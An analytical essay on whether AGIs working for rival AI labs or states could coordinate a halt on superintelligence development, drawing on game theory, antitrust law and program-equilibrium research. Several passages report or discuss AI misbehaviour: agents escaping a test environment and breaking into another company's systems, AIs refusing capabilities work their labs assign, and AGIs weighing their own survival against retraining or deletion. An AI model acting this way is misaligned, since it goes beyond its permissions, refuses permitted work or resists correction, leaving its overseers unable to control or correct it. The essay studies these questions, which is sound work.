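# Could AGIs Serving Rival Labs and States Coordinate a Halt Better Than Humans?

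## The race to superintelligence and what a halt requires

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means an AI system about as capable as top human experts across cognitive work, including AI research. Superintelligence means one far more capable than both humans and the first AGIs at nearly all cognitive work. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI are among the American companies (the "labs") at or near the front of the race to build both. Chinese developers are closing the gap, and the US and Chinese governments are also competing for the lead.

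Many of the people trying to build superintelligence would prefer that everyone slow down or stop together, but so far nobody has arranged it. If AGI arrives while the race is still on, each lab or state will have AGIs working for it, and those AGIs may have to deal with one another. An AGI's principal is the lab, company or state it acts for. Could AGIs with rival principals arrange a halt, and keep it, when the principals themselves have not? The fair comparison is with humans using all their tools, including AI.

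A halt here means that rivals jointly stop developing more capable AI until they know how to align it, meaning how to make it reliably pursue the goals its makers intend. The case for a halt rests on the risks of racing. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) identify three dangers in a race between the United States and China: the rival may reach superintelligence first, the race may start a war, and humanity may lose control of systems far more intelligent than itself. Older arms races also carried the first two dangers, but loss of control is new and would harm the winner as well as the loser.

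### What would stop and what would go on

*Coordinated pausing*, a 2023 paper by Alaga and Schuett from the Centre for the Governance of AI, set out a detailed early plan for a joint stop. Developers would test their most advanced models for dangerous capabilities, and a failed test at one lab would stop certain work at all of them. They would stop training and deploying the failed model and similar ones, restrict access to similar models already in use, and hold back related research from publication. Meanwhile they would contain the model, find out why it failed and make it safer. Work would resume only once certain safety thresholds were met.

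A halt on the development of superintelligence could begin without a failed test, as long as there is a shared judgement that nobody can yet align the next systems. It would probably last longer than a halt triggered by a failed test. It would have to stop the training of more capable systems and the research that leads to them, more and more of which is done by AI. People could keep using current models, and researchers could keep studying them.

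That line is hard to draw. Alaga and Schuett list fine-tuning (further training of a finished model) both as something to stop and as a way to make a dangerous model safer. Anthropic faced the same difficulty in November 2026, when it promised not to use a new frontier model for capabilities research for 14 days after training, but exempted work on alignment, security and safety. Tech Trenches, in *Same Song, New Ticker*, objected that Anthropic decides for itself where the boundary lies.

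In 2026, most people in the industry used the word "pacing". AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* defines pacing as moderating the time at which AIs above a specified capability level are developed. A halt is the extreme case, in which their development is delayed until alignment is ready. So a lab's support for pacing is only weak evidence that it would accept a halt.

### Why both sides race

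Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* described the labs' situation as a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side does better by defecting whatever the other does, though both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. In the example below, two labs, A and B, each choose once whether to halt or race, without seeing the other's choice. The numbers are illustrative, and A's payoff comes first in each cell.

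| | B halts | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A halts** | 2, 2 | −1, 3 |
| **A races** | 3, −1 | 0, 0 |

If B halts, A gets 2 by halting too and 3 by racing alone to the prize. If B races, A gets −1 if it halts and B wins, and 0 if it races. Racing gives A one point more in both cases, so A does not need to guess what B will do. The same reasoning applies to B, so both race and get 0, when they could have had 2 each by halting.

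Mutual racing is a Nash equilibrium, which is a combination of choices from which no player can do better by changing only its own choice. Mutual halting is not an equilibrium in this table, because either lab could gain a point by racing while the other halts. A promise to halt doesn't change these payoffs, but a penalty of more than one point for racing alone would make it worse than mutual halting for the lab that raced.

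A different view of the prize would also change the game. The payoff of 3 applies only if the winner keeps control of what it builds. Suppose a lone racer gets 3 if it keeps control and −5 if it loses control, and A puts the chance of losing control at one in four. Racing alone is then worth 0.75 × 3 − 0.25 × 5 = 1, which is less than the 2 from a joint halt. With the other payoffs as before, A is now in an assurance game, in which each side wants to cooperate if and only if it expects the other to do so. Such a game has two equilibria, mutual halting and mutual racing, and which one results depends on how much the two sides trust each other. If A thinks B will halt with probability *p*, halting is worth 2*p* − (1 − *p*) = 3*p* − 1 and racing is worth *p*, so A should halt when *p* is above one half.

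But a halt requires both labs to see the danger. If B puts the chance of losing control at one in twenty, racing alone is worth 2.6 to B, more than the 2 it would get from a joint halt. B then races whatever A does, and A, expecting this, races too. On these numbers, the halt fails if even one lab puts the chance below one in eight.

Even a very frightened lab might not stop on its own, because halting alone would leave it exposed to whatever its rival builds. Greater danger therefore makes both continuing and halting alone look worse. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) quotes a June 2026 Anthropic essay that makes much the same point, saying that a unilateral pause "would change who the front-runner is" and do little else.

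### What humans tried in 2026

In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a think tank concerned with existential risk, called on all labs to pause large training runs for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed its letter but, as Felstead notes, no lab paused.

In a July 2026 letter, "Pacing the Frontier", more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for pacing automated AI development. They described "intense competitive pressure" against slowing down alone. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company had helped shape the wording.

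Some labs have briefly paused work on their own. In July, OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into the AI company Hugging Face. Altman said the incident had forced OpenAI to pause model training, Axios reported. Anthropic paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks, according to its August post *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. In September, OpenAI paused training and evaluation of most of its capable models after one of them got unauthorised access to the internet. The company said this pause hurt its competitive position, according to Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?* These pauses show that a lab can bear a short halt after an alarming incident, but they weren't part of an agreement that obliged rivals to do anything in return.

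On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive proposed three steps for pacing AI development in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026): employee-like access for outside evaluators at each lab, coordination among companies in democratic countries, and coordination between governments, including authoritarian ones. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the four biggest labs endorsed a slower pace within nine hours. But Amodei said that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress".

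Governments did less. In September, the US and China agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said its aims were to exchange methods for testing models and to open a direct channel for serious incidents (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). Neither aim limits development. According to Bessent, Trump and Xi agreed when they met in Shenzhen on 19 November that humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI (Rediff, *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations*, 2026). At the summit, Trump also said that the United States would oppose "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle SI", his term for AI (The Daily Jagran, *Trump Claims US Leads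 In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'*, 2026).

On 30 November Anthropic announced that it would delay pre-training its next model by at least six weeks. The same day its head, Amodei (2026), called for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, including speed limits on AI that builds its own successors, and described stopping or pausing AI development as "both infeasible and undesirable". By the start of December, OpenAI's leaders had also argued for limits on how far superintelligent systems may exceed human capabilities.

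### The antitrust question

A halt among American labs also faces a legal problem. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust statute, forbids agreements in restraint of trade. Courts weigh the benefits and harms of most agreements between competitors, but they condemn a few kinds, such as agreements to limit output, without hearing any justification. Felstead points out that a joint pause has the form of an agreement among competitors to stop developing and releasing products.

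The legal risk depends on how the pause is designed. It is low if each lab decides for itself to pause, because there is no agreement, and highest if the labs sign a formal pact. An arrangement in which each lab contracts separately with the same auditor falls in between, since one firm's failed test would still suppress another firm's output. The features that would make a pause hold, which are commitment, notification, verification and penalties for cheating, would also prove in court that an agreement exists. A safety defence might fail, since the Supreme Court rejected the argument that price competition endangered the public in *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States*.

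On 18 September, four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google over an alleged agreement to slow down. The Korea Times' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) reported that the evidence in the complaint was the July letter and the executives' public replies to Amodei on 12 September. Public agreement with an essay probably does not amount to a contract or conspiracy, and the plaintiffs accept that each company is free to slow down on its own. But even a weak suit gives a lab's lawyers a reason to advise against a firmer agreement.

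Amodei asked for a narrow government waiver. Andrew Ferguson, chair of the Federal Trade Commission, one of the two federal antitrust enforcers, replied that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that seek regulation and an exemption together (The Indian Express, *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). The labs still took the request to Congress and regulators, and by 7 October the administration was calling it "moat-digging" (Koenig, 2026, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). OpenAI held that the labs could begin without a waiver. That may be right for talks about safety, but it is much less clear for an agreement to halt.

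Felstead's cleanest remedy is a law requiring developers to stop at set capability thresholds, because developers who obey it would not be conspiring with one another. Having AGIs negotiate a halt would not obviously help, since the agreement would still be between competing companies.

### Five obstacles

Antitrust law is a local obstacle that a government could remove if it wanted a halt. Five other obstacles are more fundamental: disagreement about the danger, inability to see a rival's intentions, inability to make binding commitments, disputes over terms, and outsiders who do not join.

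People disagree about the danger at every level, so in the terms of the table they are not all playing the same game. Trump has called the idea that AI will destroy humanity a hoax. Amodei believes that the right choices can make the risks very small. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, replies that making them very small would take many years of slowdown, and wants a pause in AI research and development as soon as possible.

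Rivals struggle to read each other's intentions, even when they can see some of each other's conduct. Rendall and colleagues judge that China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence, while many in Washington assume there is a race. If Rendall and colleagues are right, the two countries could be stuck racing each other only because they lack trust. Labs also have little view into each other's work. Tech Trenches observed that nobody outside Anthropic had seen the original November start date for its next model or would see training begin.

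A lab may commit to a halt sincerely and still change its mind later, and its rivals know this. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that Anthropic presented its November measures as experiments rather than permanent commitments, and that Amodei conceded self-regulation is not enough. States find it even harder to make credible commitments, because no higher authority punishes them for breaking their word. The inspections in proposed treaties are meant to compensate for this.

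Even those who want a deal disagree about its terms. A halt freezes the current ranking, which suits the leader better than the follower. Amodei wants both coordination with China and continued export controls on chips. *China Daily*, a state newspaper, called his plan a "club whose membership rules have been drafted before the guest list is announced", according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit*. Smaller Western companies have a similar complaint. Aidan Gomez, co-founder of the Canadian company Cohere, objected to rules written by a few commercially aligned firms.

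If four labs agree to halt, a fifth could still overtake them, as could a Chinese developer whose models anyone can download. Lifland argues for a deal with China because the American lead is much shorter than the slowdown he thinks alignment needs.

Rendall and colleagues suggest that AGI could help to monitor arms control agreements, could be less prone to the misperceptions that distort human decisions, and might let countries make binding commitments. These abilities bear most directly on two of the obstacles, the difficulty of seeing others' intentions and of binding oneself. It is less clear what an AGI could do about a president who thinks the danger is a hoax, or a lab that stays out of a halt. Humans could also get some of this help by using AI as a tool, without letting it negotiate for them. An AGI would also have to favour a halt itself, which it might if it too stood to lose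 from a superintelligence that nobody can align.

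## Whether AGIs would share an interest in stopping

A superintelligence that nobody can align might not share the goals of earlier AGIs or humans, and might pursue its own at the expense of both. If so, AGIs working for rival labs would have a common interest in a halt, even if their principals didn't see one.

Salib, a law professor at the University of Houston, argued in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (2024) against the common assumption that any AI able to improve itself would do so because greater ability helps with almost any goal. He writes of AIs' fears and reasons, but his argument requires only that capable, goal-directed systems act as if they had them. Manheim made a similar case in *AIs should also refuse to work on capabilities research* (2025), a post written largely for near-future AI systems.

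The argument works only if an AGI has goals that extend beyond its current task and a more capable successor would threaten those goals. The AGI must also be unable to remove the threat by aligning the successor, must expect to do better under a halt than by gambling, and must recognise all of this. People have disputed each of these conditions.

### Why a successor would be a threat

Salib starts from three familiar claims about AI risk. An AI of any level of ability could have almost any goal, almost any goal gives an AI reasons to gather resources and resist shutdown, and alignment is hard. The first two claims hold no matter who builds the system. In Salib's example, an AI that makes paper clips builds a stronger AI to collect steel. The stronger AI starts dismantling the first AI's hardware, and when the first AI tries to disable it, the stronger AI destroys the first.

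Manheim adds reasons specific to the labs. A model that does AI research for its lab is building its own replacement, and the lab will discard the old model when the new one is ready. The lab will also try to give the new model whatever goals suit the lab at the time, which may differ from the old model's goals. The labs that move fastest will probably take the least care over alignment.

An AI might accept all this if it trusted its successors, or if it expected a future without human control to go well by its own standards. Manheim replies that humans could lose control without any particular AI gaining it. The result could be Malthusian competition, which leaves every competitor with little more than survival, and he thinks this would be almost as bad for AIs as for people. That gives an AI reason for caution if it cares about the welfare of AIs in general, but less reason if it has a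 goal that would fare well under fierce competition. Manheim also doesn't show that such competition is the likely outcome.

### Whether an AGI could align its successor

An AGI might seem to have an advantage over humans in building a successor that shares its values. Human values are vague and hard to write down, but an AI is trained with an explicit formula, the objective function, that scores its behaviour. The AGI could train its successor with the same formula.

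Salib gives two reasons why this might fail. The first is that if the formula credits each system only for its own paper clips, copying the formula into a successor creates a stronger competitor for the same metal. The AGI could avoid this by having both systems share a single score. The second is that the AGI may not care about the score at all. Training can instil a goal that only accompanied a high score, a failure known as goal misgeneralisation. An AI rewarded for bending metal into paper clips might come to value bending, while its successor might find that casting clips is more efficient and come to value casting. The successor would then score better on the shared formula, but the first AI would still see it as a disaster.

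Researchers have observed goal misgeneralisation in simple systems. Salib describes an AI that earned rewards in a virtual world by opening chests, each of which needed a key. During training there were always more chests than keys, so every key was useful. When researchers put the AI in a world with twice as many keys as chests, it still gathered all the keys before opening the last chest, though half were useless. To pass on the goals it had actually learned, an AGI would first have to find them among billions of parameters. Humans face the same unsolved problem when they try to read an AI's goals.

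When Salib posted a shorter version on the Alignment Forum, several commenters objected that much self-improvement is safe. They said an AI could run on faster processors, add a search engine or learn more about the world without changing its goals. It could also make temporary copies to help with research and delete them before their goals drifted. Salib agreed that some improvements are less risky. He limited his claim to those that could plausibly change an AI's goals in unplanned ways, and suggested that the safer ones would be less likely to transform its abilities.

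Another commenter proposed small changes with regular backups, so that the AI could undo any change that damaged its goals. Salib answered that an AI whose goals had changed would want to keep the new ones and would not restore the backup. This answer is weaker if an unmodified copy keeps the backups and decides when to use them. But the copy would still have to notice the change, which gets harder as the improved version becomes more capable than the copy.

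A commenter on Manheim's post raises a more worrying objection. The commenter expects the first AI that matches a top human researcher to find it fairly easy to become much more capable while keeping its values. It could direct its own learning, for instance by choosing its own curriculum, much as people grow wiser over a lifetime but far faster. It could also study and alter its own program and the process that created it. And because the best available methods had just produced this AI, using them again might produce similar systems.

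If that is right, an AGI could want its rivals to stop while it continued. The same commenter guesses that a lead of a few months would let an AGI that improved itself carefully stay ahead of more reckless competitors. Closely matched AGIs might agree that each would improve only itself, but that wouldn't be a halt, since they would all keep becoming more capable.

Simple goals could also be easier to preserve through an upgrade than a complicated set of human-like values, so the AIs with the least regard for people might have the least reason to wait. However, it is uncertain how much a goal's complexity affects the difficulty of alignment.

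A further objection is that a machine only slightly smarter than humans might solve alignment. A commenter on Manheim's post argues that an AI would have done what Manheim asked if it worked on alignment when its lab had told it to work on capabilities. But an AGI that learned to align its successors with its own goals, rather than with human ones, would lose its own reason for a halt and leave humans as exposed as before.

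### How long the shared interest might last

According to Salib, whether an AI refrains from building a more capable system depends on the order in which it gains three abilities: recognising the danger, building such a system, and aligning it.

| Order in which the abilities arrive | What the AI would do |
|---|---|
| Recognising the danger comes first | Wait until it can align an improved system |
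| Improvement, then recognising the danger, then alignment | Improve itself for a time, then wait until it can align the next system |
| Alignment first, or improvement followed by alignment | Improve itself without waiting |

Salib thinks recognising the danger is easier than advancing AI or solving alignment. Most people can follow the argument, but only a few can push AI beyond the state of the art, and nobody has solved alignment. Building a better system also requires some understanding of what a goal is and how a more capable agent might pursue it, which is nearly enough to see the risk. He therefore predicted that progress would level off for a time once AIs reached roughly human ability, "at least if AIs have their way".

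Salib noted that GPT-4, an OpenAI model released in 2023, could already explain the danger, including the danger to AIs themselves. Yet AIs are doing a growing share of AI research, which suggests that being able to explain the argument is not enough to make a system act on it or to give it a say in what its lab does.

*Won't AIs fix their own flaws as they get smarter?*, part of the online material for the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, takes the opposing view. It argues that AIs that can improve themselves probably will, and that they will correct whatever they regard as flaws. An AI might even choose to drop one of its drives, for example by replacing something like curiosity with a more efficient calculation of what information is worth. A change to an AI's goals does not threaten the AI if it would approve of the change.

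But this view concerns AIs that can already reshape themselves as they wish, while Salib's AGI can build a stronger system without being able to control what that system will want. Both could be right about different stages. AGIs would then share an interest in stopping from the time they can build stronger systems until they can reshape themselves as they wish. That period could last for years or end before rivals had negotiated anything.

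### Systems without lasting goals

None of this gives an AGI a reason to stop if it has no goals beyond its current task. A present-day AI agent asked to speed up code for AI chips will probably rewrite and test it. The agent is very unlikely to ask whether the code will one day help to train a rival to itself. Its apparent preferences may also change with its instructions, leaving no stable goal for a successor to threaten. Even an AGI that reliably wanted to please its developers might think only about their next request, while preventing superintelligence is a long-term project.

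Manheim accepts that his argument probably won't persuade current systems, because they have little agency or autonomy. He expects this to change as AIs start to direct their own research. To design a successor that does what its makers want, an AI would have to understand the incentives acting on it, and from this the AI would see that it was undermining its own position.

That may hold for an AGI that runs a whole research programme, but labs could divide the work among narrower systems. Salib acknowledges that humans might improve AI using systems unaware of their own situation, and calls this a serious danger. A lab that wanted to avoid objections would have a reason to build such systems. Even if all but one AGI declined to work on a successor, the remaining one could still build it.

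An AGI without goals of its own could still help bring about a halt if its principal wanted one and told it to. Its support would depend on the principal, so it would not work toward a halt if the principal preferred to race.

### When a gamble looks better than a halt

An AGI that controlled its own future would have good reason to wait to build a successor until it could align it. An AGI under human control might not, because its overseers might retrain it, delete it or use it for purposes it opposed. It could decide that a stronger AI was more likely than its overseers to share its goals.

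Suppose an AGI scores futures from 0, where its goals come to nothing, to 1, where they succeed completely. It expects a halt under its present overseers to be worth *h*. It thinks a successor would share its goals with probability *s*, which would be worth 1, and would otherwise destroy everything it values. On average, it then does better by gambling on the successor than by halting whenever *s* is greater than *h*. If *h* is 0.6, the successor must have more than a 60% chance of sharing its goals, but if *h* is 0.05, a 10% chance is enough.

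One answer is that *s* is probably low. Two systems don't share values just because both are AIs, and a superintelligence produced by many rounds of redesign might have little in common with the first AGIs. But a low *s* favours a halt only if the AGI's prospects under human control are better.

For that reason, the way labs treat their AIs could affect whether a halt is possible. One commenter under Manheim's post points out that future AIs may keep learning after release, so that each copy accumulates its own experience. Storing all of this could be expensive, and labs might routinely delete it. AIs in that position could have more reason to gamble than most humans do. The commenter compares them to people who find the present so dreadful that they would rush to superintelligence despite the risk.

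Labs could raise *h* by storing old models and their accumulated data instead of deleting them, since a stored model doesn't age while it waits. Another commenter describes an AI that mainly wants to survive and expects its lab to replace it. This AI could help humans stop superintelligence in the hope that they would later revive the AI. Some people are known to keep promises, but nobody knows whether a misaligned superintelligence would. The prospect of revival would appeal less to an AI that wanted to survive only as a means to some other goal, if that goal were more likely to be achieved under a superintelligence.

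In tabletop exercises, people playing misaligned AIs have refused to build superintelligences they did not expect to control. An AGI that saw no chance of a halt or of surviving might act differently. One commenter suggests that it could try to get as much of what it valued as possible in the short term.

### Convenient beliefs and clearer thinking

An AGI could have an interest in stopping and fail to recognise it. One commenter under Manheim's post argues that AGIs would face the same pressures that keep humans racing. An AGI could reason that if it refused to build its successor, another company's AI would go ahead anyway. Training would also favour beliefs that made the AGI more productive, such as that current techniques are good enough to align the next system. Labs could retrain an AGI that objected.

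The reply is that people race largely because they are unsure whether the danger is real or how large it is. If it is real, AIs that think more clearly should become surer of it, and the most capable AIs matter most for either racing or stopping. Human abilities stay much the same in the meantime, so human disagreements take longer to settle. If the danger is small, AIs should likewise become surer of that.

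This reply is persuasive for questions where mistakes soon become obvious. An AGI that is wrong about a chip design finds out when the chip doesn't work, but it might not discover that it was wrong about its successor's loyalty until it is too late. Until then, a lab could keep rewarding a convenient belief with no failed test to correct it. Greater general intelligence would help, but it might not overcome training that favors this one belief. If rival labs used similar data and training methods, their AGIs could even come to share the same mistake, and their agreement would look like evidence that they were right.

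### What agreement on the danger would change

Suppose the AGIs do agree, and are correct. To work out the effect on the race, take the illustrative payoffs used earlier: 2 each for a joint halt, 0 each if both race, 3 for racing alone and −1 for halting alone. In that example, the risk fell only on a lone racer. Now suppose that any race, whether by one side or both, has the same probability *p* of ending in a catastrophe worth −5 to each side. Assume also that each AGI values these outcomes as its principal would.

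As before, racing alone is worth 3(1 − *p*) − 5*p* = 3 − 8*p*, which is less than the 2 from a joint halt when *p* is greater than 1/8.

If the other side races, however, stopping is still a mistake. If both race, each gets −5*p*. A side that halts alone gets −(1 − *p*) − 5*p*, or −1 − 4*p*, which is lower whenever *p* is less than 1. In this model, stopping alone doesn't prevent the catastrophe, and it loses the race if there is no catastrophe. So if both sides agree that the danger is above 1/8, the prisoner's dilemma becomes an assurance game, but mutual racing is still an equilibrium.

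The greater the danger, the less trust a halt requires. Let *q* be the probability that the other side halts. Halting is better than racing by 8*p* − 1 if the other side halts and worse by 1 − *p* if it doesn't. Halting is therefore better when *q*(8*p* − 1) > (1 − *q*)(1 − *p*), which simplifies to *q* > (1 − *p*)/(7*p*).

| Chance of catastrophe | Racing alone | Both racing | Halting alone | Trust needed to halt |
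|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/20 | 2.6 | −0.25 | −1.2 | No amount is enough |
| 1/4 | 1 | −1.25 | −2 | More than 43% |
| 1/2 | −1 | −2.5 | −3 | More than 14% |

An AGI that put the risk from racing at one in four, and thought its rival equally likely to halt or race, should halt. If two AGIs both put the risk at one in twenty, they would both race even though they agreed completely. Clearer thinking therefore helps bring about a halt only if it leads both sides to a high enough estimate of the risk.

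The result also depends on the assumption that a second racer adds no danger. If competition makes both sides careless, stopping alone could make everyone safer. Suppose a race between two sides ends in catastrophe half the time, and a lone race a quarter of the time. Halting alone is then worth −2 and joining the race −2.5, while a joint halt is still worth 2 and racing alone 1. Each side therefore does better by stopping, whatever the other does. But if the more careful side stops, the remaining racer could be the more dangerous of the two, and halting alone would look worse than it does in the table.

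An AGI that didn't care which lab won would also find it easier to stop, because it would gain nothing from its principal's victory, but one that fully shared its principal's desire to win would face much the same incentives as its principal.

Salib notes that AI development may be an assurance game and that reaching the better outcome would still require difficult cooperation. He thinks AIs could manage this more easily than humans, partly because there would be few AIs able to improve themselves at first. That advantage would shrink as labs built more of them. He also suggests that AIs could reveal their intentions by letting one another read their code.

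## Cooperation between programs that can read each other

Game theorists have studied what happens when players can read each other's code, as Salib suggests AIs might. In a program game, each player submits a computer program instead of choosing a move. Each program reads the other's code and then picks a move for its player. Two programs form a program equilibrium if neither player can do better by submitting a different one. The idea dates from the 1980s, and Moshe Tennenholtz named it in 2004.

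In the race to superintelligence, the players would be the labs or states, and the programs would be the AGIs acting for them. The payoffs are the same as in the first example (2 each for a joint halt, 0 each for a race, and, if only one side races, 3 for that side and −1 for the other). In the ordinary game, A's choice doesn't affect B's, but if B's program can read A's, changing A's program can change what B does.

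AI developers could show one another their systems' source code, which people can't do with their own minds. In an interview with Filan (2026), *49*, Caspar Oesterheld, who studies cooperation between AI systems at Carnegie Mellon University, gives the example of a charity that uses an AI system to decide its donations. The charity could publish the system's code, and other donors' systems could respond to it. Researchers have found three main kinds of program that can stabilize mutual cooperation, which here means a joint halt.

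### Cooperating only with a copy

The oldest design halts if the other program's text is identical to its own, and races otherwise. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) calls it CliqueBot because it cooperates only with a clique of copies.

If both labs submit CliqueBot, the texts match, both programs halt and each lab gets 2. If A submits anything else, B's CliqueBot races, and A gets 0 at best. Neither lab can gain by switching, so the joint halt is an equilibrium, even though the payoffs are still those of a prisoner's dilemma.

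But CliqueBot races if the other program's text differs by even a single space. A CliqueBot written as "if the texts match, halt; otherwise race" would also race against one written as "if the texts differ, race; otherwise halt", though the two rules are the same. Two labs that were both ready to halt, and had both written sensible programs, would end up racing. A longer list of acceptable texts would help a little, but somebody would have to work out in advance which programs belonged on it.

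The labs could also agree on the exact text beforehand, as Oesterheld points out. That might work for a short program that both labs had promised to obey, but not for the AGIs themselves, since rival labs' systems will never match character for character.

A better program would respond to what the other program does, however that program is written. The obvious way is to run the other program and copy its move. This works if only one side does it, but if both do, A's program runs B's, which runs A's, and so on, and neither reaches a decision. The other two designs avoid this loop in different ways.

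### Cooperating on proof

FairBot, as Barasz and colleagues call it, is a program that looks for a mathematical proof that the other program will halt when it faces FairBot. It halts if it finds one and races otherwise. *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (Critch, Dennis and Russell, 2022) studies a version called DupocBot, short for "defect unless proof of cooperation", which searches only for proofs up to a set length.

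Neither version can halt while its rival races, as long as the proof system proves only true statements. FairBot races against a program that always races, because no proof that the program halts exists, and halts against one that always halts, because a proof is easy to find.

Two FairBots cooperate when they meet, but this result is much harder to see. To prove that B's program will halt, A's program seems to need a proof that B's program will find a proof that A's program will halt, and so on without end. Critch and colleagues put the puzzle to about 100 computer science graduate students and faculty, who discussed it in small groups for around five minutes. About 95% of them wrongly guessed that the search would fail and both programs would defect.

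The reason is Löb's theorem, a 1955 result in logic about formal systems that can prove facts about arithmetic, and so also about computer programs. If such a system can prove "if P is provable in this system, then P is true", then it can prove P itself. Surprisingly, this means that even a reliable system can prove that sentence only when it can already prove P. Gödel had earlier shown that no consistent system of this kind can prove its own consistency.

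To apply the theorem to two FairBots, let P be the statement "both programs halt".

1. If P is provable, each program can find a proof that the other will halt.
2. A FairBot that finds such a proof halts. So if P is provable, both programs halt, and P is true.
3. These are simple facts about the two programs' code, so the proof system can prove them. It can therefore prove "if P is provable, then P is true".
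4. By Löb's theorem, the system can prove P. Each program finds the proof, and both halt.

The proof of Löb's theorem avoids the endless regress by using a sentence that refers to itself. This sentence, S, is "If S is provable, then both programs halt." Logicians have a standard way to construct such sentences. If S is provable, the system can check the proof, so it can also prove that S is provable. Combining this with S gives a proof that both programs halt, and by step 2 they then do halt. This argument shows that if S is provable, both programs halt, which is S, so the argument is a proof of S. Since S is therefore provable, both programs halt. The argument is finite, so neither program has to follow the other's reasoning through endless levels.

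FairBot is much less brittle than CliqueBot. Two FairBots can cooperate even if they are written in different programming languages or, within limits, use different proof systems. Critch and colleagues also show that DupocBot cooperates with a program that checks a weaker condition, that DupocBot will cooperate *if* the program does. The result also holds without certainty. If each program halts with probability *q* once it has proved that the other will halt with at least that probability, both halt at least 2*q* − 1 of the time, which is at least 90% when *q* is 95%.

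However, DupocBot halts only if it can prove that the other program will halt. If that program's code is too convoluted for a short proof to exist, DupocBot races, even if the other program was going to halt. A population of DupocBots would therefore reward labs for building systems that others can understand.

### Why the default matters

The two FairBots' code is as consistent with both racing as with both halting. They halt because each searches for a proof that the other will halt. Critch and colleagues also consider CupodBot, the reverse of DupocBot, which cooperates unless it finds a proof that the other program will defect. With a long enough limit on proofs, two CupodBots both defect, even though CupodBot seems more generous than DupocBot because it cooperates by default. Löb's theorem applies in the same way, but the self-fulfilling prediction is now that both will race.

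Two AGIs that each halted only because they had no evidence against the other might no longer halt once they could read each other's code. Critch and colleagues advise human institutions that are about to reveal their inner workings to change their policy first, from cooperating unless there is proof of bad intent to cooperating when there is proof of good intent.

In 2022, nobody had proved what would happen if a DupocBot met a CupodBot. In November 2026, *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues) proved that DupocBot races and CupodBot halts, as Critch and colleagues had conjectured.

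Duclaux and colleagues argue from symmetry. If you swap the words "halt" and "race" throughout DupocBot's code, you get CupodBot. Their proof system treats the two words alike, so swapping them turns any valid proof into another valid proof of the same length. The two programs must therefore make opposite moves when they meet. DupocBot never halts against a rival that races, so DupocBot races and CupodBot halts. The result holds for this particular proof system. A system that handled the two words differently would break the symmetry, which was the difficulty in 2022.

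The programs fail to coordinate. CupodBot halts, but DupocBot doesn't, because it finds no proof within its limit that CupodBot will halt. Labs that relied on such programs wouldn't need identical code, but they would have to agree on what counts as a reason to stop.

### What a limit on proof length changes

The original FairBot can search forever, which no real computer can do. If the search is limited, the outcome can depend on the limit. Critch and colleagues give the example of a CupodBot facing a program that always defects. If CupodBot checks only proofs of up to 10 characters, it can't prove that its opponent will defect, so it cooperates and loses. With a limit of a billion characters, or about 200,000 pages, it finds the proof and defects. Too low a limit makes DupocBot race when it could have halted, which is a safer mistake than CupodBot's.

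In 2019, Critch published a version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length. It shows that two DupocBots still cooperate if their limits are high enough, even if the limits differ. But a program that tried every possible text in alphabetical order would take a time that grows exponentially with the length of the proof. Critch and colleagues say the designers could put the known proof first in the search, so that both programs would find it in a fraction of a second. Checking a proof is far easier than finding one, so two labs could have their AGIs find the proof in advance, and the programs would only have to check it. The more freely each lab wrote its own program, though, the harder it would be to supply a proof that worked for both.

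Even with good search methods, a program may be unable to predict some of its rivals. A program may halt only because its own search for a proof has failed, and to predict this, its rival must prove that the search failed. Nobody knows whether such a proof can fit within the same limit as the search. Duclaux and colleagues studied every pairing of twelve programs, including each program with itself, and worked out what happens in 69 of the 78 pairs. The other nine depend on this unsolved problem.

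The problem matters for PrudentBot, a more opportunistic variant of FairBot. Barasz and colleagues regard it as a flaw that FairBot cooperates with a program that would cooperate with anyone, since it gets 2 when it could have got 3. Their PrudentBot cooperates only if it can also prove that the other program would defect against a program that always defects. With unlimited proofs, PrudentBot cooperates with itself and with FairBot, and defects against the unconditional cooperator. With limited proofs, Duclaux and colleagues find that two PrudentBots cooperate only if the unsolved problem comes out favourably, and otherwise both defect. A lab that wanted to exploit naive rivals could therefore miss out on a halt with careful ones. If both sides put the risk of catastrophe above the one in eight worked out earlier, they have no reason to take that chance.

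Even specialists can misjudge what these programs will do. Critch and colleagues described a program that defects if it can prove the statement "if this program cooperates, the other defects". They stated that it would cooperate with a program that always cooperates, but Duclaux and colleagues proved that it defects against every program if the limit on its proof search is high enough. Whatever the other program does, finding the proof would make this program defect, and the statement would then be true by default because this program does not cooperate.

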